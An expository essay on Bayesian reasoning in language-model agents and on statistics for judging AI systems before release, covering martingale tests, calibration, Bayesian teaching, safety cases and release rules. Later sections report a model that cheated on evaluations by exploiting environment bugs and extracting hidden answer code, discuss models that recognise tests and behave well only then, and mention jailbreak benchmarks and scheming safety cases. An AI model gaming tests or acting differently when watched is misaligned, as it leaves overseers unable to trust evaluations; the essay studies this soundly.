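This is the posterior predictive probability, with concepts as the hypotheses and their frequencies in the training data as the prior. It is one possible explanation of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that no other predictor adapts faster, on average, to tasks from the training mixture.

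The argument describes an ideal predictor, but a real network has limited capacity, and its prior reflects the training text, which may contain nothing like the new contractor. Developers also train models further to follow instructions and complete tasks, using scores other than log-loss. Even a model that predicts well may still make poor choices.

### The martingale test

Researchers can test for Bayesian prediction without knowing the prior. An agent that has seen two destructive scripts out of ten might give the next one a 1/4 probability of being destructive. Suppose it imagines the next result before predicting the one after. With probability 1/4 it imagines a destructive script and raises its estimate to 4/13, and with probability 3/4 it imagines a safe one and lowers its estimate to 3/13. The average is 1/4 × 4/13 + 3/4 × 3/13 = 1/4, the same as before. Imagined results are not evidence,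 so they should not change the agent's probability on average.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this martingale property into a test. It applies to exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. For such data, every Bayesian predictor satisfies

P(xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) for every k ≥ 1

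In one example, a drug company has results from 50 of the 100 patients in a trial. It has a language model generate the other 50 results and uses them to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model lacks the martingale property, its forecast can depend on which missing patient's result it generates first.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. They compared each model's results with those of a reference Bayesian model.

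| Data in the prompt | Further results generated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin | 25 | Most models passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of three coins |
| 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve | 50 | All models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings |
| 80 patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

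Long runs are a hard test because a model that makes errors at 1% of steps has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. But the failures in the tasks involving bell curves and patients came from shorter runs.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty shrank at the right rate as examples accumulated. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had few examples. On coin flips, the larger GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. They suggest that training to follow instructions may be the reason. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The models are now several generations old, but the test is still useful.

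### The price of an order effect

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models fail such tests and measure how much the failures increase log-loss. Suppose the correct probability is 10%, and a model gives 5% or 15% depending on the order of the examples. The average of its two predictions is exactly right, but using only one order adds about 0.023 bits of log-loss per prediction, averaged over the two orders. Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra log-loss always equals the error of the order-averaged prediction plus a penalty for using only one order.

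They measured the total for two sizes of Qwen2.5, after mixing a 1% share of uniform guessing into the predictions. With 256 yes-or-no results in the prompt, the extra log-loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. With four possible outcomes, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. With few examples, the predictions were much closer to a Bayesian's than to the observed frequencies, which give zero probability to anything that has not yet happened. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse at continuing a noisy numerical relationship, with an extra 0.39 bits after 25 pairs of numbers and 0.13 bits after 100.

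Part of the order effect comes from how these networks represent position. Chlon and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and found that order had no effect on a network without position information. All four common ways of encoding position produced an effect, though the penalty for even the worst order they sampled was less than 0.01 bits per observation.

A probability error that adds little log-loss can still lead to the wrong action, as can happen with the closest hypothesis in a misspecified class. Suppose a script has a 5% chance of being destructive, the model puts it at 2.2%, and the threshold for asking first lies between the two. The error adds only 0.019 bits of expected log-loss, but the agent runs the script when it should ask.

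Other tests examine the probabilities that models state. *BASIL* (2025) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It elicits a model's prior and posterior, then compares the posterior with the one that Bayes' theorem gives for that prior. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's prior predicts which way its belief will move. A positive slope indicates entrenchment, a tendency to move further towards whatever the model already favoured.

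Such slopes are easy to misread. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the score to agents and warns that noise in the measured beliefs biases it. If noise accounts for a tenth of the variation in the measured priors, a perfectly Bayesian agent gets a slope of −0.1 and appears to overreact. A wrong prior can also produce predictable movement. An agent that starts with a risk estimate of 1/2 for a contractor whose scripts are nearly all safe will keep lowering that estimate, even though it follows Bayes' theorem. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids the problem of a wrong prior by testing a model's predictions against results the model generated.

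### Coherent probabilities and calibrated ones

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares human and GPT-5 estimates of the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states in the 2020 election. The human estimates came from 553 people surveyed before the vote. GPT-5 gave its estimates in November 2025, answering once in the role of each participant, with instructions to give first impressions and ignore the known result.

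| Check | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the sum of the two candidates' chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Judgments that rated "A and B" above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Judgments that rated "A or B" below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. Its estimate for one candidate was therefore available when it gave the other's, which may explain why the two summed to almost exactly 1. GPT-5 still made errors in about a fifth of the combined judgments, which is enough for a Dutch book if its probabilities set the prices of bets.

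Coherent probabilities can also be wrong. GPT-5 put Trump's chance in Georgia about 10 points above Biden's, and Biden won the state. A single result cannot show that a model is miscalibrated, because calibration is how closely its probabilities match the frequency of events over many predictions.

Language models' calibration seems to vary by task. Papamarkou and colleagues base their warning about overconfidence on 2026 work by Kaddour and colleagues on agents' stated chances of success. Chlon and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice questions in school mathematics. It answered about 43% correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average. Averaging its predictions over eight orders of the examples reduced this gap only to 31 points. Models from the same family had predicted coin tosses almost as well as a Bayesian, so a designer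 cannot assume that a model calibrated on one task will be calibrated on another.

### Learning from a Bayesian assistant

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models update their beliefs about a person. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. There are 624 possible users, each with different preferences, so a program called the Bayesian Assistant can start with a uniform prior and calculate the exact posterior over them.

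Choosing at random gives 33% accuracy. The Bayesian Assistant reached 58% on new sets of flights after one round and 81% after five. Over the same rounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%, and Llama 3 70B from 45% to 58%. Human participants rose from 39% to 47%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning, describing the flights purely in numbers, and running 30 rounds instead of five brought no meaningful improvement.

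The researchers then trained three smaller models on example conversations. In one version of the training, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it made the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. The table gives each model's final accuracy in per cent with no extra training, with training on correct answers, and with Bayesian teaching.

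| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 / 61 / 76 | 38 / 62 / 75 | 37 / 53 / 68 |
| Hotels | 37 / 53 / 66 | 41 / 56 / 65 | 36 / 48 / 59 |
| Web shopping | 54 / 61 / 73 | 59 / 63 / 70 | 43 / 66 / 69 |

The extra training used only flights, so the gains on hotels and real shopping products show that the skill transfers. Bayesian teaching beat training on correct answers in every case, though by only three points for Qwen on shopping.

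Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training on answers that are always correct. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the model cannot know, so much of it is noise to a learner. The Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on information that the model also has. By the earlier argument about log-loss, training on correct answers should lead to the same predictions with enough data, but the researchers used only ten conversations per user.

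Qiu and colleagues also recruited 500 people to act as users. The untrained models did well from the start, because guesses such as a preference for cheap flights are often right, but they didn't improve over the rounds. The models trained with Bayesian teaching did improve, and they outperformed the Bayesian Assistant. People's choices did not always match their stated preferences, but the Bayesian Assistant is built on the assumption that they always do. Its hypothesis class was therefore misspecified, and the trained models were more robust to these inconsistencies.

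Qiu and colleagues leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason in words, would benefit in the same way.

### Beliefs that don't reach the action

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate a user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5. A program then calculated the best flight from these ratings. Its choices were generally more accurate than the models' own recommendations, which suggests that the models had information about the users that they did not fully use.

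In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside the trained Gemma models using probes, which are simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The version with Bayesian teaching agreed with the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When it disagreed, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to the Assistant's last choice, so it tended to disagree where the decision was close.

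Probes recovered beliefs about the user's preferences from both versions, more accurately from the one with Bayesian teaching. The researchers fed these beliefs into the exact decision rule and found that the version with Bayesian teaching recommended flights about as well as its beliefs allowed. The other version did not use all the information it held when recommending flights. Copying beliefs into it from the version with Bayesian teaching raised its agreement with the Assistant, but not to that version's level. Bayesian teaching had therefore improved both the beliefs and their use.

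A probe can find information that a network never uses. In the same study, the accuracy of the decoded beliefs did not predict how closely a model's choice probabilities matched the Assistant's. The experiments that altered or copied beliefs are therefore stronger evidence that models use them than the probes alone.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines agents that reason at length before they move through simple grid worlds. The agents' reported uncertainty falls as they approach a decision, but individual changes in belief do not consistently explain changes in the preferred action. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the agent's action tended to follow the transplanted text. The researchers conclude that some failures arise when an agent turns information into action, though their measurements do not identify the cause of each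 failure.

### Exploration and ambiguity

The flight task does not test exploration, because the model sees the user's choice whatever it recommends. A test of exploration needs actions that reveal different amounts of information. The earlier example with two linked scripts would work, because the Bayes-optimal agent declines the script when there is only one but asks about the first when there are two. A model that asks in both cases may just have a habit of asking.

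The equivalent check in a bandit problem is whether a model tries an arm it knows little about more often when many pulls remain than when only one does. Testing the language-model version of Thompson sampling described earlier would not show this, since its designers supplied the rule for exploring. The biochemical study comes closer to such a check because it estimates agents' beliefs from their actions during a sequential search as well as from a language model's judgments.

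An apparent gap between belief and action may also reflect aversion to ambiguity. Suppose an agent puts the chance that a script is destructive at 2.55%, which is low enough to run it, but asks about it anyway. It may be guarding against a range of probabilities, like the earlier agent with a credal set. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) allows for such agents when it tests whether stated beliefs fit actions, because its definition of goal-directed behaviour includes approximate maximisers and agents that maximise their worst-case expected utility.

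A researcher could tell the explanations apart by showing the model a log in which 255 of 10,000 similar scripts were destructive. If the model now runs the script, it was probably avoiding ambiguity earlier. If it still asks, it either assigns different losses from those in the table or isn't acting on its stated probability.

### Defects or the wrong description?

Some of these results can be read as evidence that departures from the theory are defects that scale and training will remove, but others count against that reading. Imannezhad and colleagues recount that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 often made errors with combined events and that GPT-4 made fewer, and GPT-5 made far fewer than people did. Larger Qwen models predicted better than smaller ones, and Bayesian teaching improved performance on tasks outside its training data. But GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3 on the martingale test with coins, so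 later training can undo coherence. An order effect that comes from position encoding also need not disappear as models get larger.

Expected-loss theory may instead be the wrong description of language-model agents, because they may have no stable probabilities or losses, only responses that vary with the wording of a prompt. Failed tests alone do not establish this. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a Bayesian model can help explain a system that fits it only roughly, and that knowing where the system deviates can be useful.

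*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a more direct criterion. If a model acts as if it holds a belief, a single number should predict its answers to many different questions with reasonable accuracy. The study finds that stated probabilities are fairly good measurements of such beliefs, especially in highly capable models. This favours the first reading, but the theory also requires an agent's actions to fit the number when the losses change.

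The script example can be used to test this. An agent that assigns probability p = 0.01 to the script being destructive runs it while the loss from running a destructive script is below 309, and asks when that loss is higher. If that loss is instead fixed at 100, the same agent asks only while the loss from asking about a safe script is below 0.89. A model that switches at 309 in the first test but keeps asking in the second until the loss from asking reaches 5 acts as if p were 1% in the first test and 5.4% in the second.

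Researchers would first need to estimate the model's own losses from scripts with known odds, because the model may not use the losses in the table. They could then infer a probability for each new script from some of the model's choices, and use that probability to predict its other choices under new losses and wordings. Repeating each question would show how much of the prediction error is random.

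If these predictions improve in larger models, and training on flights also improves them for scripts, the departures are probably defects. If a range of probabilities for each script predicts better than a single number, a rule for credal sets describes the system better. If every new wording needs its own probability, even in large and well-trained models, neither theory describes the system, and a designer could not use its stated probabilities to predict what it will do.

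## Judging a system before its conditions of use are known

A developer that cannot predict an agent's behaviour from its stated probabilities can still test it before release. But at that stage nobody knows which tasks the agent will get or who will try to abuse it. The people deciding on release therefore face the same kind of problem as the database agent faces with an unfamiliar script. Their options are to release the system, restrict it (with a guardrail, for instance) or hold it back, and their hypotheses are the ways it might behave in use.

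### What a test score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a system's failure rate on it is an expected loss. If Q(t) is the share of test tasks of type t, and L(t) is the system's average loss on them, then

average loss on the benchmark = Σₜ Q(t) L(t)

A benchmark's designer chooses its mix of tasks, usually without knowing the mix in use. Suppose agent A fails on 1% of routine scripts and 40% of scripts that touch backups, while agent B fails on 5% of both. If one test in twenty involves backups, A fails on about 3% of the tests and B on 5%, so A looks better. At a company where half the scripts touch backups, A fails on 20.5% of all scripts and B still fails on 5%.

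*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, searches for values of t where L(t) is large instead of averaging over t. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) examines JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and finds a 90% probability that, for at least one request, the tested model responds safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found that request could get a harmful answer on almost every try, however good the model's average was. The largest loss that testers find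 is only a lower limit on the worst case, because a better attacker might find a larger one.

To calculate regret, evaluators also need to know the lowest loss that any system could achieve on each task, and they often don't. An agent that fails to fix 30% of reported bugs may be a poor programmer, or those reports may lack the necessary information. Evans adds that this minimum must exclude rules that are right only by luck, because such a rule could have zero loss, and regret would then equal loss. Evaluators can use human experts or an earlier model as the baseline instead, but they then learn only how the system compares with those experts or that model.

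### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a developer runs an agent on 1,000 tasks and it never fails. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common way to estimate the failure rate, which starts with a uniform prior, as the database agent did with a new contractor. The uniform prior is the beta distribution Beta(1, 1). A Beta(a, b) prior has a mean of a/(a + b), and s failures in n tests change it to Beta(a + s, b + n − s), so the posterior here is Beta(1, 1001).

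A developer whose earlier agents rarely failed might start with a Beta(0.1, 10) prior, which has a mean of about 1% and puts much of its weight on failure rates near zero.

| After 1,000 tests with no failure | Uniform prior | Beta(0.1, 10) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 1 in 1,002 | 1 in 10,101 |
| 95% upper bound on the rate | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| Expected failures in a million uses | 998 | 99 |
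| Probability of no failure in a million uses | 0.1% | 50% |

The expected number of failures is the mean rate times the number of uses. The second developer expects 99 failures but also sees an even chance of none, because the average combines systems that almost never fail with a minority that would fail hundreds of times. The two developers' estimates differ by a factor of ten, even though they have seen the same tests. If one of the 1,000 tests had failed, the first developer would expect 1,996 failures per million uses and the second 1,089, a difference of less than a factor of two.

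Kaur derives the number of clean tests that a release decision needs. Let R be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. Releasing has the lower expected loss when the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/R. Suppose an unsafe system causes harm at rate p and an acceptable one at half that rate. Then n clean tests multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by

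[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ

With R = 100 and even prior odds, the developer needs 915 clean tests if p is 1%, 9,204 if p is 0.1% and 92,097 if p is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. A thousand clean tests would be enough if p is 1%, but if p is 0.1% they would lower the probability that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 38%. The required numbers depend on how the developer defines the two hypotheses, and would fall by about half if an acceptable system were one that never caused harm.

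### Correlated tests and tests that a model can recognise

These calculations treat every test as an independent draw with the same chance of failure. But test authors often write many variants of a few templates, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. Kaur uses a standard approximation in which n tests in groups of m, with correlation ρ within each group, count as about n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent tests. A thousand tests in groups of 25 with ρ = 0.1 therefore count as about 294, and the 95% upper bound under a uniform prior rises from 0.3% to 1%.

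Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. One answer per prompt is enough to estimate an average failure rate if the prompts are a fair sample of use, but it reveals little about what happens when a user repeats a request until it works. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled fixed prompts repeatedly and found some failures in every model it tested.

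Persistence matters even more for tasks with several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails every time. Suppose a failed attempt in real use sends the agent back to the beginning. The test results then support, with 97.5% confidence, the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent instead keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Both calculations assume that the agent's chance of success at a step is never higher in use than in the tests.

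A model that can recognise a test breaks the assumption that tests resemble use. Suppose the developer with the uniform prior also gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that the model recognises every test and behaves well in it, but fails in 1% of real uses. A clean record is certain under this hypothesis but had a probability of only 1 in 1,001 under the uniform prior, so it raises the probability of test recognition from 1% to 91%. Including the hypothesis raises the expected failures per million uses after a clean record from 998 to about 9,200. With the Beta(0.1, 10) prior, a clean record was much more probable, so the probability of test recognition rises only to 1.6%, but the expected failures still increase from 99 to about 256. More clean tests of the same kind would make test recognition more probable under either prior.

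When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model showed substantial situational awareness and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Its cheating and concealment of misbehaviour were fairly overt, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported them. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because those models could have learned to evade detection.

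Developers can check whether a test can reveal a problem by running it on a reference model they know has the problem. Kaur recommends this but notes that the check makes the test seem more useful than it is if the new model recognises that it is being tested and the reference model does not.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A pass-or-fail record treats a query that causes harm once in 200 answers the same as one that never does. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, uses this difference to forecast failures. The study measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows a specified bad behaviour. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

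Let q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−log(−log q(n)) = c + d log n

for some constants c and d. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reasons to expect this straight line for many distributions. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set and extend it to larger n.

With this formula, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log q(n) by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The factor is then 0.75, so the forecast is 0.56% for one query in 10,000 and 2.1% for one in 100,000. A deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces the behaviour about once in 50 answers, even though testing a thousand queries once each would probably not have produced it at all.

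The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

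The direction of an error also matters to someone deciding whether to release a system. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

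Most of the misuse forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. All of them relied on the assumption that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, which would be false if attackers adapted to the model. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test set, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries.

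### How the scoring of cheating changes the result

Evaluators also have to decide how much loss to assign to each outcome. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In some tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules. In one, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

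| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, by that measure, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 could not fully automate AI research.

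The ranking of two models can also reverse depending on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks, cheats on 20 and fails 20, while model B solves 70 and fails 30. If cheating counts as failure, B leads by 70% to 60%. If it counts as success, A leads by 80% to 70%. If evaluators exclude those tasks from A's score, A leads by 75% to 70%.

The right loss depends on the decision. For a customer, a cheat can be worse than an honest failure because it looks like finished work. For someone who needs to know whether a model could cause harm, counting a cheat as a failure may understate the danger, since getting around the rules can itself take skill.

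### How confident can a safety case be?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a decision-maker should be in one. They took a fragment of a case about cyber misuse, which claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim rests on seven components. If all of them are necessary and they are independent, the confidence in the claim is the product of the seven confidences. To reach 95% overall, each has to be at least

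0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

Adding up the seven doubts gives almost the same requirement, and that calculation is still valid as a lower bound when the components are correlated. Barrett and colleagues think confidence this high would be very hard to justify, and the full safety case has many more components.

The calculation can penalise careful teams, because spelling out another necessary step lowers the score. Adding a separate argument for the same claim raises it. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. In practice, two arguments from the same team may share a mistake, so the true figure may be lower.

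The probability that a risk is acceptable also has to be combined with the loss if it isn't. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It found that the case left the loss undefined because it did not define severe harm. The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model, and they disputed its premise that an AI system would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no stealth, crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024.

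*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports that the test results in DeepMind's case only weakly confirmed its stronger claims about what the model could not do. A decision-maker could be 99.3% confident after seeing such weak evidence only if they were nearly that confident before seeing it.

### Release rules when evidence is thin

Many release rules compare an estimate with a threshold. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.25. A Bayesian also needs only one estimate, the mean failure rate, if losses are proportional to the number of failures and the developer has to make a single final decision. But the threshold should come from the losses, and with few tests the mean depends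 heavily on the prior.

Suppose the agent that passed 1,000 tests without a failure would be used a million times. Each failure has a loss of 1, and holding the agent back has a loss of 500 in forgone benefits. For the worst-case rules, the developer considers failure rates up to 0.3%, the 95% upper bound under the uniform prior.

| Rule | Recommendation | Loss if the true rate is 0 | Loss if the true rate is 0.3% |
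|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, Beta(0.1, 10) prior | Release | 0 | 3,000 |
| Expected loss, uniform prior | Hold | 500 | 500 |
| Worst expected loss over both priors | Hold | 500 | 500 |
| Minimax | Hold | 500 | 500 |
| Minimax regret | Release for one use in six | 417 | 917 |

The minimax-regret choice is to release for one use in six, which limits regret to 417 at either extreme. If the developer guarded against every rate up to 100%, the share would fall to one use in 2,000. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026), a study of economic policy, gives conditions under which doing nothing is the only minimax choice and the only minimax-regret choice. It still favours a cautious Bayesian rule. That rule's worst-case loss is often close to the minimum in two simple models, and the rule does much better than doing nothing in most other cases.

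A decision-maker can also give the two mistakes different weights. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by the economist Aleksey Tetenov for a choice based on one noisy estimate of a policy's benefit. The decision-maker minimizes the largest weighted regret by adopting the policy only if the estimate exceeds a threshold, which is zero when the weights are equal. A regulator who considers a harmful release ten times as bad as a needless delay can therefore express that judgment by requiring stronger evidence, as a Bayesian can through Kaur's loss ratio.

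Assessors of safety-critical software often use a credal set, which is a set of priors. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let the assessor specify only the probabilities that the evidence supports, and then find the worst prior that fits them. Suppose an assessor gives 90% probability to failure rates up to 1 in 10,000 and 10% to higher rates. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 uses is at least 88%. The worst prior puts the 10% at a rate of about 8 in 10,000, which is high enough to cause failures in later use but low enough to have produced none in the tests. For the next million uses, the guaranteed chance of no failure is practically zero, because the other 90% could lie entirely at 1 in 10,000. Salako and Muhammad add that even small correlations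 between failures can change such results significantly.

A developer that can reverse its decision can do better than choosing once. With the uniform prior, it could run a pilot of 4,000 uses and then release the agent if there was at most one failure. This lowers the expected loss from 500 to about 426. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving vehicles, in which safe operation at one stage tightens the conservative bounds used for the next. Use would grow slowly at first. If the developer wanted at least a 90% chance of no failure in each stage, a uniform prior would allow only 111 uses in the first stage, and the agent would need 66 stages without a failure to reach a million uses. A pilot helps only if the developer notices failures and can survive them, so it offers little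 protection against a single irreversible disaster.

The losses in the table also fall on different people. If the agent is released and fails often, its users and others it affects bear most of the 3,000. If a safe agent is held back, the 500 falls on the developer and on those who would have benefited from the agent. Suppose the developer bears the whole loss from delay but only a tenth of the loss from failures. Even with the uniform prior, its expected loss is about 100 if it releases the agent and 500 if it holds it back. It therefore releases the agent, although holding it back is better for everyone taken together. The developer would have to bear just over half of the loss from failures before it preferred to wait.

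An outside evaluator can count everyone's losses, but only if it is free to report what it finds. METR warned the public not to rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.
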